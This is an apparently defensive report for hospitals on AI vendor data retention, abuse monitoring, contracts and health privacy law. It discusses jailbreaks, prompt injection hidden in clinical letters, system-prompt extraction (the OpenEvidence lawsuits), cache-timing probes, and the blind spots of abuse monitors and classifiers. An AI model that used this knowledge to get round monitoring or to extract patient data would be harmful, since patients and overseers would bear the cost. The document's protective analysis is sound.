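By default, OpenAI keeps API usage logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. These logs may contain prompts, answers and safety classifier results.

OpenAI's rules for patient data have loosened since 2024. The healthcare addendum it used in November 2024 allowed PHI in the API only with zero data retention, and only at endpoints (addresses for single functions, such as chat or file storage) that supported it. In January, OpenAI (2026) listed endpoints that customers could use for PHI with either zero data retention or a setting called modified abuse monitoring. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), dated March, calls both settings "modified retention". A later OpenAI help page requires modified retention "unless OpenAI specifies otherwise".

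Both settings keep prompts and answers out of the abuse logs, so OpenAI's staff have no logged text to review. OpenAI could still store patient data under either setting. Zero data retention stops the main chat endpoints from saving answers, but endpoints for uploaded files and search indexes keep their contents until the customer deletes them, and the January list allows PHI in those endpoints too. OpenAI may also hold encrypted KV cache entries for up to 24 hours. Under either setting, it keeps images for manual review if a classifier flags them as possible child sexual abuse material.

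Under the March guide, OpenAI may indefinitely keep classifier results (the type of classifier, the dates, the number of flags and the confidence scores), but no customer text or summary of it. If these results indicate persistent or serious violations, OpenAI can act against the account. OpenAI could therefore know that an account set off a poisoning classifier 40 times in one day without being able to check whether the user was a toxicologist or intended to poison someone. OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* with a customer called MQO Research, signed in August 2024, already contained nearly the same clause.

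OpenAI may also withdraw modified retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. It may impose "Safety Retention" to investigate or prevent severe risks, which lets it keep text that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Under "Private Retention", it keeps encrypted text for automated checks and allows human review only if the law requires it. A hospital with a BAA can continue to send PHI under either arrangement, so a BAA does not in itself guarantee that OpenAI will keep no text.

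These rules apply to the API. Under the March guide, OpenAI keeps ChatGPT Enterprise conversations for the length of the contract unless the customer deletes them or chooses a shorter period. ChatGPT for Healthcare has a separate guide, so a hospital needs to check which guide its contract refers to.

### What Anthropic and Microsoft keep

Anthropic offers a BAA for its HIPAA-ready API, which does not require zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, a customer can't combine the HIPAA-ready API with zero data retention in one API organisation. A customer can instead have a BAA for an ordinary API organisation with zero data retention, but that organisation normally can't use Anthropic's most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.

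For those models, which Anthropic calls Covered Models, it keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days, and automated systems check them. Anthropic's staff can't read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in cases such as an automated flag. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. For chats flagged as breaking its usage policy, Anthropic lists retention periods of up to two years for the text and up to seven years for the classification scores. A hospital should ask whether those periods apply to its own product.

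Microsoft analyses prompts and answers on its Azure service for harmful content and patterns of misuse. If its software flags something, a Microsoft reviewer may examine a stored sample, according to Microsoft Tech Community. Customers with highly sensitive data can apply to opt out of text storage and human review. Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

| Arrangement | Text kept to detect abuse | Who at the vendor may read it |
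|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Human reviewers |
| OpenAI API, modified retention | None, apart from flagged images | Nobody, apart from flagged images |
| OpenAI API, Safety Retention | Flagged text | Human reviewers |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | At least 30 days | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Microsoft Azure, default | A sample of flagged text | Human reviewers |
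| Microsoft Azure, modified monitoring | None | Nobody |

### Comparing requests without showing them to the vendor

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find patterns across requests while preserving zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks for zero-retention customers examine each interaction separately. With the new system, the customer stores the text on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's software compares related requests there. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full alert and can investigate it.

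Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's position that keeping text for 30 days was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". But in September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system similar to OpenAI's that lets customers keep the text in their own cloud storage and have their own staff review the alerts. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, until that system is ready, some customers can get temporary zero data retention for internal use of several of these models, while real-time classifiers and enforcement continue.

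Both companies' designs still require someone to keep the text for a while. They change who holds it, which may matter a great deal to a hospital's lawyers, but the hospital then has another store of patient data to protect.

Neither announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* quotes the security chief of Abridge, the scribe vendor, praising OpenAI's cooperation, but he doesn't claim that the system catches attacks. Tetali, who leads related work at OpenAI, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges for such designs in *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

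The systems may also be aimed at threats other than those that most concern a hospital. Anthropic names attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials as things it looks for. A clinician who gets a chart assistant to recommend a forbidden dose, or a competitor who samples a model for memorised notes, may trigger neither alert.

### What the hospital has to watch

When the vendor keeps no text, the customer has to do much of the monitoring. OpenAI makes customers with either form of modified retention responsible for their users' compliance with its policies, and in its March guide it tells them to set up their own tools to monitor users. ChatGPT for Healthcare provides audit logs and role-based access, and OpenAI's BAA covers its Compliance API, an interface for retrieving workspace records.

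Zero data retention can also leave the hospital without a record. Anthropic lets a hospital read local sessions of its Claude Code and Cowork tools through a similar interface for up to 30 days. However, it doesn't capture Claude Code sessions if the hospital has zero data retention for that tool. The hospital can send usage data to its own monitoring software instead. By default, those data include the content of Cowork sessions, and Anthropic's BAA doesn't cover the exported copy.

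A hospital can monitor only its own users. If someone at Fenwick tests guesses about Eastgate's patients, the requests appear in Fenwick's and Corvane's logs but not in Eastgate's. Nobody at Fenwick is looking for harm to Eastgate, so Corvane can't rely on the hospitals to detect attacks between customers. Likewise, if a scribe company uses one OpenAI account for all its hospitals, only the scribe company can tell which hospital sent a request.

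Eastgate may not hear of unsuccessful attacks either. In its November 2024 addendum, OpenAI agreed to report security incidents, but the addendum itself counts as notice of trivial failed attempts, such as port scans and wrong passwords, so OpenAI need not report each one. A buyer should ask whether a failed attempt to read its records from another customer's account counts as trivial.

### Why most alerts are false

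Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests.

Real alerts: 0.95 × 100 = 95

False alerts: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Share of alerts that are real: 95 ÷ 10,094 = 0.9%

At two minutes each, checking all the alerts would take about 336 hours a day, the work of 42 people on eight-hour shifts. Legitimate requests outnumber attacks by almost 10,000 to one, so even a decent detector, which wrongly flags only a small share of legitimate requests, raises far more false alerts than true ones.

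The table shows the same calculation for better detectors and for two of the classifiers that Li and colleagues tested on MedHarm and medical exam questions.

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% caught, 1% false positives | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 95% caught, 0.1% false positives | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% caught, 0.01% false positives | 95 | 100 | 49% |
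| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 99 | 73,993 | 0.1% |
| OpenAI-omni-moderation | 46 | 2,000 | 2.2% |

Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of alerts that are real attacks to only 1.0%. Reducing false positives would raise it much more. The last two rows are rough estimates because real questions and attacks differ from those in the test sets.

### How to get fewer and better alerts

Corvane can score accounts instead of individual requests. Suppose the million requests come from 20,000 accounts that send 50 each, and two of these accounts send all 100 attacks. Corvane alerts a reviewer only if the detector flags at least five of an account's requests in one day. An ordinary account has about a 0.015% chance of reaching five by accident, so about three of the 19,998 will do so. Each attacker will have about 47 flagged requests. The reviewer has about five accounts to examine instead of 10,094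 requests, two of which belong to attackers.

This calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random, but some doctors regularly ask questions that look dangerous. If 200 of the accounts belong to palliative care and intensive care specialists, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of their requests, an average of about 114 of them will reach five flags each day. Corvane could reduce this by comparing each user with others in the same specialty. Account scoring also fails when attacks are spread across many accounts. If 100 accounts sent one attack each, the rule would probably miss all of them.

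The rule uses only the number of flags per account, so it works without stored text. Someone must then decide whether the two accounts are dangerous, and if the vendor has no text, it must ask the hospital. Microsoft usually lets a customer explain or correct the problem before it suspends access, so the hospital can point out that the flagged user runs a poisons unit.

Scoring works best when one person can't open many accounts. A hospital's staff login ensures this, and a service that admits individual clinicians can check their professional licences. Neither check stops someone who has stolen a doctor's password. Anthropic reports misuse of its customers' stolen credentials and considers it difficult to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour. Eastgate may see a login from an unfamiliar place while Corvane sees unusual questions, and either sign may seem too weak to act on until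 they share what they have seen.

Staged review applies a slower, more careful check only to requests that the first detector flags. Suppose the second check confirms 90% of the real attacks and 2% of the false alarms. About 285 alerts would remain, of which 86 (30%) would be real attacks. The result would be worse if both checks made the same mistakes, which is likely if both are models that react to drug names. With zero data retention, the second check must also finish before the service discards the text, and any later review by a person depends on the hospital's own records.

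### What rate limits can stop

A rate limit caps how many requests an account may send in a given time. It mainly delays training-data extraction, which may take thousands of samples. If someone is monitoring requests, the delay gives them time to notice the attack, since few doctors send 100 requests a day that all begin with the same sentence from a discharge letter. Corvane should also limit each tenant's total requests, so that an attacker can't get around the account limit by using several accounts at one hospital.

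To stop a cache probe, the request limit only has to slow the attacker until the cache deletes the entry. If the limit is 100 requests a day and entries last 24 hours, the cache would delete the entry long before an attacker could recover a medical form by Zheng and colleagues' method, which took more than 1,000 requests. But a Fenwick employee who wants to confirm one suspected diagnosis may need only one request, and Corvane has to separate the caches to stop that. The limit does not affect the network observer, who sends no requests.

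For prompt injection, Corvane can limit what the assistant does for each question, for example how many charts it may open or messages it may send. A limit on Dr Lind's questions would restrict the wrong person, because the attacker is whoever wrote the injected text.

Rate limits help against jailbreaks that need many attempts. If each variation of a prompt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can send 300 variations succeeds 95% of the time, while one who is stopped after ten succeeds 9.6% of the time. But many of the medical jailbreaks measured so far, such as the exam framing, often work on the first or second message. Any limit that lets Dr Lind do her work would also let an attacker send two messages, so Corvane has to check answers before showing them.

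## What usage terms and contracts can enforce

If Corvane traces suspicious requests to a Fenwick account, its contract with Fenwick determines whether it can, for example, suspend the user, suspend the whole hospital or claim compensation. Eastgate's contract with Corvane determines what Eastgate can claim if those requests exposed its patients.

### How the documents fit together

A hospital that buys an AI service usually accepts several documents at once. OpenAI's published documents are an example. Its services agreement of 1 May 2025 contains the main bans and the limits on liability, and it incorporates the usage policies and the service terms, which add rules for particular products. An order form records what the hospital has bought. To use the service with PHI, the hospital also signs a healthcare addendum with a BAA attached.

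If these documents conflict, the BAA overrides the addendum, and on health matters the addendum overrides the rest. The order form, the service terms, the agreement and the usage policies follow, in that order. A hospital that wants a special promise, such as one about separate caches, has to get it into the order form or an amendment to the addendum, because OpenAI's agreement cancels any terms that a customer puts on its own purchase order.

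Two hospitals that use the same product may be under different versions of these documents. OpenAI can change the agreement by posting a new version, with at least 30 days' notice if it considers the change material. A change generally applies to a customer that ordered through a web page and keeps using the service, but not to an order form that both sides signed before OpenAI announced the change. A hospital should therefore keep a dated copy of every document that applies to it.

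The last layer is the hospital's own staff policy. OpenAI's agreement makes the hospital responsible for all activity under its account and forbids it to let its users break the bans. If Dr Lind jailbroke the assistant, a vendor with such a contract would hold Eastgate responsible rather than her. If Eastgate's policy doesn't cover jailbreaks, the hospital could be answerable to the vendor for conduct it has never told its staff to avoid.

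Staff can also break the terms without attacking the service. Under OpenAI's service terms, updated in November 2026, customers may not use ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyse medical images or signals such as ECG waveforms. Users must also verify its information and not rely mainly on its output for decisions about a patient. A policy that only requires staff to follow the vendor's terms is unlikely to stop a cardiologist from uploading an ECG.

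### What the bans cover

The bans in OpenAI's services agreement fit some attacks much better than others. The last column of this table gives a plain reading of the wording, which a court might interpret differently.

| Conduct | Closest ban in the agreement | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Bypassing protective measures or safety mitigations | Yes |
| Using several accounts to get round a rate limit | Circumventing rate limits or usage limits | Yes |
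| Copying the model's behaviour | Model extraction, and using output to develop competing models | Yes |
| Obtaining the system prompt | Trying to discover the service's underlying components | Probably |
| Extracting memorised text | Extracting data other than as the service permits | Probably, although the attacker uses ordinary prompts |
| Membership inference | The same | Doubtful, since the attacker may learn one fact and extract no text |
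| Timing a shared cache | The same, or violating a third party's rights | Doubtful, since the attacker only measures how fast answers arrive |

None of these bans mentions other customers. A Fenwick employee who tested guesses against Eastgate's cache could argue that every request was ordinary and that the server's response times were freely observable. Corvane could rule out this argument by forbidding users to access, infer or confirm another customer's data by any means, including by measuring response times.

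OpenAI's consumer terms, as of July 2026, contain almost the same ban on bypassing safety measures. Their ban on extracting data is narrower, because it covers only automatic or programmatic extraction. A user who typed every request by hand might not breach it, so the vendor of a patient-facing assistant should not copy that wording.

### What the vendor promises in return

OpenAI promises not to use a customer's prompts and answers to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. A hospital should decide in advance who may give that agreement, so that an administrator can't give it by changing a setting.

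The agreement is weaker on separation between customers. It describes how OpenAI gives each customer its own workspace and organisation ID, but it contains no specific promise about caches, memory or logs. A customer's affiliates share its workspace and ID unless they place their own orders. If a health system with ten hospitals uses one account, a cache shared only within a customer's organisation would still serve all ten.

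OpenAI promises "reasonable and appropriate" security measures in its *Data processing addendum*, and the services agreement refers to a separate list of them. OpenAI can change that list. If a change materially weakens security overall, the customer may end the contract, but only by giving notice within five business days of the change. A hospital would therefore have about a week to notice the new text, assess it and decide to leave. OpenAI does not apply the same security measures or audits to beta features, and it accepts no liability for those features.

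The November 2024 version of OpenAI's healthcare addendum makes the customer responsible for matching each answer to the right patient and, if it resells the service, for returning the answer to the right hospital. A scribe company that built its product on OpenAI's API would therefore be responsible if its own software sent one hospital's note to another. The customer also agrees that all the PHI it sends is the minimum OpenAI needs, even if its assistant sends a whole chart to answer a question about potassium.

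Under the liability limits, the vendor may bear little of the cost of a leak. If a hospital pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and a leak exposes 400,000 patients, the annual fees come to $0.50 per exposed patient.

General limit in the services agreement: the last 12 months' fees = $200,000

Limit in the healthcare addendum: the greater of $1,000,000 and 3 × $200,000 = $1,000,000

Most the hospital could recover per patient under the addendum: $1,000,000 ÷ 400,000 = $2.50

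Unlike the general limit, the addendum's limit has no exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, though the law may impose one. The hospital agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim against OpenAI over a use that broke the agreement, and the general limit does not apply to that promise. One employee's misuse could therefore cost the hospital more than OpenAI would pay it for a leak.

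A hospital can also lose some of its own protection if its users misuse the model. OpenAI covers customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's copyright, but not if their users disabled or ignored its safety features. The hospital would probably lose that cover if a user jailbroke the model into reproducing a book.

### What a contract can do after an attack

Suspension is the quickest remedy. OpenAI may ask a hospital to suspend a user who breaks the agreement, and may suspend the user itself if the hospital doesn't act promptly. It may also suspend the whole hospital for a violation, without warning if necessary. Suspending an AI scribe in an emergency department would disrupt care, so the hospital needs a plan for working without the service.

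A ban may deter users who could lose a job or a company. Nobody knows how many people it deters, because those who decide against an attack leave no evidence.

A contract can't stop the server from answering a prohibited request, and it matters only if someone notices the breach. A contract between Corvane and Eastgate can't bind the person who hid an instruction in the outside clinic's letter, and it can't recover disclosed data. OpenAI agrees to delete a customer's content within 30 days after the agreement ends, with some exceptions, and under the BAA it will certify on written request that it has returned or destroyed all PHI. Those promises cover at most the copies held by OpenAI and its subcontractors, not a competitor's screenshot.

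Most of these remedies fail when the account holder has used a false identity. Corvane can close the account, but it can't claim compensation from a person it can't find, and the same person may open another account the next day.

Victims of an attack by another customer may be unable to enforce the attacker's contract. OpenAI's services agreement, for example, gives rights only to its two parties. If Corvane's contracts copied that clause, neither Eastgate nor Mr Hale could enforce Fenwick's promise not to probe. Eastgate could only press Corvane to act, claim against Corvane for poor separation, or rely on laws that apply without a contract. The same clause prevents a hospital from enforcing OpenAI's promises to the company that supplies its scribe. The scribe company has to pass those promises on in its own contract with the hospital.

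OpenAI's terms also send most disputes to a single private arbitrator, although either side may ask a court to stop unauthorised use or abuse of the service. Few such disputes therefore lead to public rulings, so OpenEvidence's lawsuits are unusually informative.

### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

OpenEvidence sued three competitors in 2025 over questions they had asked its assistant. It filed the first suit, against Pathway Medical and its chief medical officer, Louis Mullie, on 26 February in the federal court in Massachusetts.

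OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) accuses Pathway of dozens of attempts over many months to get past the assistant's safeguards and obtain its system prompt. OpenEvidence restricts the full version of its service to licensed medical professionals. It alleged that Mullie, who lives in Montreal, registered with the National Provider Identifier, a publicly searchable number for US health-care providers, of someone in Florida. It also alleged that Pathway used the platform again after receiving a demand to stop, while OpenEvidence was still installing measures to block it. OpenEvidence said it believed that Pathway had hidden other activity behind false names, but it did not know how much Pathway had obtained.

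OpenEvidence accepted that companies test each other's products, which it compared to a soft-drink maker buying a competitor's bottle and tasting it. It argued that trying to get the system prompt was like sneaking into the competitor's premises for the recipe. It claimed theft of trade secrets, breach of contract and unfair competition. It also relied on two federal laws: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers getting round technical protection for copyrighted works.

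Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed in June, describes the same events as a single 15-minute chat in November 2024. Pathway pointed out that OpenEvidence had never alleged that Pathway obtained any part of the system prompt. It said the assistant had replied, in various ways, that the questions were outside its scope. Mullie had used his real name and email address, and as a Canadian doctor he had no American identifier to enter. Pathway also accused OpenEvidence's technical lead of engineering, who is not a doctor, of registering for Pathway's product as one.

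Pathway also argued that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not apply to public websites, and that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret or stated a proper claim under its terms of use. It noted that some leading AI companies, including Anthropic, publish their system prompts. OpenEvidence had not shown its own prompt to the court, even confidentially.

Lawyers and academics interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) thought OpenEvidence's trade-secret claim was difficult. Trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by studying it. James Grimmelmann of Cornell University said extracting system prompts was a widely practised form of reverse engineering, and thought OpenEvidence had exaggerated the damage. Fabio Marino, a lawyer, said a user with legitimate access who merely asked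 the right questions could argue there was no misappropriation. The alleged use of someone else's credentials strengthened OpenEvidence's case, because it could count as "improper means".

These experts also thought that a ban in the usage terms could help show that a user acted improperly, but wouldn't necessarily show that the vendor had a secret or had protected it. Camilla Hrdy of Rutgers University argued that a company can't create a trade secret by releasing a product to the public under terms that ban reverse engineering. On this view, a vendor that relies on its terms instead of technical protection may weaken its legal position.

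No court ruled on whether Pathway's questions were unlawful. Doximity announced in August 2025 that it was buying Pathway, and OpenEvidence withdrew the suit that October. The withdrawal was "without prejudice", so OpenEvidence could sue again, and it planned to pursue the same allegations in its case against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).

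OpenEvidence had filed that second case on 20 June 2025. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* reported the company's allegation that Doximity's engineers had posed as doctors to get proprietary code out of the assistant. The timeline in Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* shows that Doximity asked the judge in September to dismiss the suit as an attempt to stifle fair competition. By November two rivals were accusing OpenEvidence in court of a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation".

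When considering a request to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim, so a claim that survives this stage proves nothing about what the defendant did. The Doximity case got as far as a dispute over discovery, the process in which each side has to hand over evidence. Manganis (2026) reports in *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle* that OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the judge on 15 October 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle both the suit and a counterclaim. Five days later, Hughes reported that OpenEvidence and Doximity had settled.

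The third suit, against Veracity-Health, concerned violations of OpenEvidence's terms of service. It also ended in a settlement, which OpenEvidence reported to a California court on 31 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

None of the three suits produced a verdict, so it is still unclear whether asking a model for its system prompt breaks the law. The suits are better evidence of which claims a vendor is prepared to maintain. Steptoe reported that OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claims against Doximity and kept those for breach of contract. A contract claim does not require proof that the system prompt was secret, but the vendor must show that the defendant accepted the terms and broke them. It can recover little unless it also shows a loss, which is hard if the assistant refused to answer.

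The circumstances were also unusually favourable to enforcement. OpenEvidence had transcripts of the questions and could name its opponents, which were businesses with something to lose. Even so, the dispute with Doximity lasted about 16 months. A hospital whose patient records had leaked to an unknown person would have no defendant and, under zero data retention, might have no transcript.

### Bans on probing and honest research

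A ban on probing applies to researchers as well as attackers. Researchers found many of the flaws that vendors have since repaired, including those in Microsoft's Azure Health Bot and OpenAI's shared embedding cache. If researchers stop probing for fear of a lawsuit or a suspended account, such flaws remain for attackers to find.

Vendors also have good reasons for caution. Probing a live clinical service may expose real patients, whatever the researcher intends, and a researcher's requests look the same as an attacker's in a log. A company accused of spying on a competitor can also claim that it was doing research. Pathway defended its use of OpenEvidence's assistant as ordinary evaluation of a competitor, while the complaint called similar conduct a cyberattack.

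Vendors can reduce the conflict by authorising tests in advance. The vendor and the tester can agree in writing on the accounts, dates and methods. A vendor can also set up a disclosure programme, publishing rules under which anyone may report a flaw, as Heidi Health has done. A safe harbour adds a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow the rules. An invitation to send reports is much less useful without that promise, because the report itself is evidence that the researcher broke the usage terms.

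For a clinical service, useful rules would require researchers to use invented records and their own test accounts, and to stop as soon as they see anyone else's data, which Tenable's researchers did. The rules should also set a date after which the researcher may publish. Otherwise, the vendor could use the programme to keep a flaw secret.

A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. It can't waive the rights of a hospital whose records a researcher opens, or prevent a prosecution. It may also fail where one vendor builds on another's model. OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to let their users bypass its safety measures, and it counts everyone who uses a customer's application as a user. A scribe company that builds a product on OpenAI's API and invites researchers to jailbreak it may therefore breach that agreement. The company should get OpenAI's consent first, and the researchers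 should ask to see it.

Hospitals face the same difficulty when they test what they have bought. Every hospital should be able to run an exercise like Dana-Farber's on its own assistant, but the bans in OpenAI's services agreement contain no general exception for such testing, so a hospital should get written permission first.

### Clauses a hospital can negotiate

A clause is useful only if someone can check it. Eastgate can't check a promise of "industry-standard isolation". But if Corvane promises never to use a cache entry created by one customer to answer another, Eastgate can test that with two accounts and some random text, as Fahey did.

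| Clause | Evidence that the vendor complies |
|---|---|
| Separate search indexes, caches and internal credentials for each customer | Configuration records, and a yearly test in which one test customer tries to read another's invented records |
| Separation of hospitals at the model supplier as well | The account or cache setting used for each hospital, and the same test run through the finished product |
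| No training or fine-tuning on the hospital's data, by the vendor or its suppliers, without a named officer's signature | A list of data sources for every model version, and the suppliers' matching contracts |
| A retention period for each kind of data, including flagged text and classifier results | Exported settings and deletion logs |
| Notice of incidents within a fixed number of hours, including failed attempts to reach the hospital's data from another account | An incident register, and a rehearsed notification |
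| Suspension of the user before the hospital, except in an emergency | A written procedure with contacts on both sides |
| Permission to test, with a safe harbour for the hospital and its contractors | A signed scope, consent from the model supplier, and a written reply to each finding |
| Notice before the vendor changes the model, the filters or the system prompt | A change log, and refusal tests repeated on the new version |
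| Deletion when the contract ends | A certificate that covers backups, search indexes and suppliers' copies |
| A liability limit based on the number of patients | An insurance certificate for at least that amount |

Several of these clauses would improve on OpenAI's standard terms. The November 2024 addendum, for example, requires OpenAI to report incidents "promptly", without setting a deadline in hours. The services agreement gives customers a copy of the latest independent audit report once a year if they ask in writing. That report is useful evidence of ordinary security controls, but the hospital should check whether the auditor examined the KV cache and the search index, since an audit of staff passwords and building access would not cover either.

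The promise not to train is the hardest to verify from outside. Eastgate could put an invented patient record containing a long random code into a test workspace and later check whether a new model can complete the code. Success would be strong evidence that Corvane had trained on the workspace. Failure would prove little, because a few queries can miss memorised text. The test is also an attempt to extract training data, so Eastgate would need the permission clause before running it.

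A large health system can ask for all ten clauses. A small clinic that accepts standard terms on a web page probably can't negotiate any of them, but it can still ask each vendor for the evidence in the right-hand column and compare the answers before it chooses. If the clinic can press for only one change, that change should be separation between customers. The clinic can train its own staff and limit what its assistant may open, but it can't control what the vendor's other customers do.

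## What health, privacy and AI law adds

Mr Hale has signed nothing with Corvane, and Eastgate's contract may let it recover only a few dollars for each patient whose data Corvane leaks. Health, privacy and product laws also give the hospital and the vendor duties that they can't remove by contract.

### What HIPAA requires of both sides

HIPAA binds most health-care providers, health plans, and the vendors that handle PHI for them. Such a vendor is legally a business associate even without a signed BAA. HIPAA's Security Rule, which covers electronic PHI, applies directly to Corvane as well as to Eastgate and Fenwick, so neither side can transfer its duties to the other.

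Each organisation must accurately and thoroughly analyse the risks to the PHI it holds and reduce them to a reasonable level. Although the rule doesn't mention prompt injection or shared caches, Eastgate should still cover referral letters and the assistant's permissions, and Corvane should cover its search index, cache and training data. Goh and colleagues suggest that, before deployment, the vendor should document where the training data came from, hospital IT should verify this and the tests for hidden triggers in the model, and a clinical governance committee should oversee tests of the model's medical reasoning. This is practical advice, not a legal standard, but following it would give a hospital something to show an investigator.

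The rule also requires access controls, including a unique identifier for each user, so Corvane would struggle to defend a master login that opens every chart at both hospitals. Audit controls must record and examine activity in systems that contain PHI, and each organisation must review those records regularly. The rule does not require organisations to keep the full text of prompts, so zero data retention doesn't in itself break it, but keeping no record of who opened which chart probably would.

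Some measures, including encryption, are "addressable", which means an organisation can forgo them if it documents why they are unreasonable in its circumstances and adopts a suitable alternative where one exists. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed making these measures mandatory, with few exceptions. The proposal would also require yearly penetration tests, vulnerability scans every six months and a map of the network, according to *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026). Hospitals would also have to get yearly written verification that their vendors use certain technical safeguards. A network map might be especially useful to a hospital whose scribe company sends patient data on to OpenAI, since the map would have to show that route.

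None of this is in force. HHS has moved its target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes* (2026). The firm reads the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finish the rule. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that such dates are planning estimates and that the existing rule still applies. A hospital that wants yearly verification from Corvane before any final rule takes effect has to put it in the contract.

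### When HIPAA presumes a breach

If someone acquires, sees, uses or discloses PHI in a way that HIPAA's privacy rules forbid, the law presumes a breach that the hospital must report. The hospital or vendor can overcome the presumption only by showing a low probability that the data were compromised. It must consider at least four factors:

- what the data were and how easily someone could identify the patient
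- who received them
- whether that person actually acquired or viewed them
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk since

The notification duty has narrow exceptions, for example when a member of staff opens the wrong chart in good faith while doing their job and doesn't use or share what they saw. The duty also doesn't apply to properly encrypted data if the key is safe, but this seldom helps with a language model, because its answers have to be readable.

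The burden of proof makes logs valuable. If Corvane can't tell whether a misdirected answer reached anyone's screen, Fenwick can't easily show that nobody read it and may therefore have to notify patients who were never at risk.

### Health chatbots outside HIPAA

CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people a week ask ChatGPT about their health. In July 2026 OpenAI launched a dedicated space for them, Health in ChatGPT. When Eastgate gives its patients a chatbot as part of their care, HIPAA covers the hospital and the vendor. If Mr Hale downloads his own records and uploads them to a consumer chatbot, HIPAA generally doesn't protect that copy, because the company is working for him and not for Eastgate. HIPAA still protects the original in Eastgate's chart.

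Other laws cover some of what HIPAA leaves out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as sharing health data after promising not to. Its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records to tell users and the FTC about a breach, including a disclosure the user did not authorise. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act restricts what companies may do with consumers' health data and, unlike HIPAA, lets residents sue.

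According to Mondaq's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026), the FTC recently withdrew a 2021 policy statement that had extended these breach duties to health apps. A policy statement only explains how an agency interprets a rule, so withdrawing it didn't repeal the rule. The FTC had already rewritten the rule in 2024 to cover many health apps, so it may have withdrawn the statement just because it was no longer needed, or it may intend to enforce the rule less strictly. It is also unclear which chatbots keep a "personal health record" at all. A service that imports records from several hospitals fits the definition much better than a general chat window where someone types a symptom.

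### European rules on security and memorised data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If our two hospitals were in Europe, they would normally be controllers and Corvane their processor. Article 32 requires both to provide security that suits the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost, and to test it regularly. A vendor's duties under this article can therefore grow as researchers publish new attacks and defences. Separate caches for different customers are now well documented and fairly cheap, so Corvane would find it hard to justify a shared cache for patient data.

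The GDPR can also cover a model's weights if the model has memorised personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. The assessment has to consider all the means that the vendor or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

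The Board expects authorities to examine documentation of how the developer chose and cleaned the training data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how the model withstood tests for membership inference and for reproducing training text. A vendor without this documentation may fail to show that its model is anonymous, even if nobody has extracted anything from it.

The opinion gives no number for "insignificant". Whether a model passes depends on how many queries an attacker is reasonably likely to send, because repeated queries can reveal a detail that a single query misses. It also depends on whether the attacker could know which prompt to use. A model that would fail on a public website may pass if only Eastgate's staff can query it.

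If the model isn't anonymous, storing and running it is processing of personal data. Corvane then needs a legal basis, and patients can ask for access or erasure. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model's weights contain no personal data, although its answers may. In September 2025, in a case about pseudonymised comments rather than AI, the EU's highest court accepted that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another who has no realistic way of identifying the people. A vendor might argue on that basis that a model is personal data for Corvane, which still has the training notes, but not for a hospital that only uses it. No court seems to have decided this for a clinical model.

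### Article 15 of the AI Act

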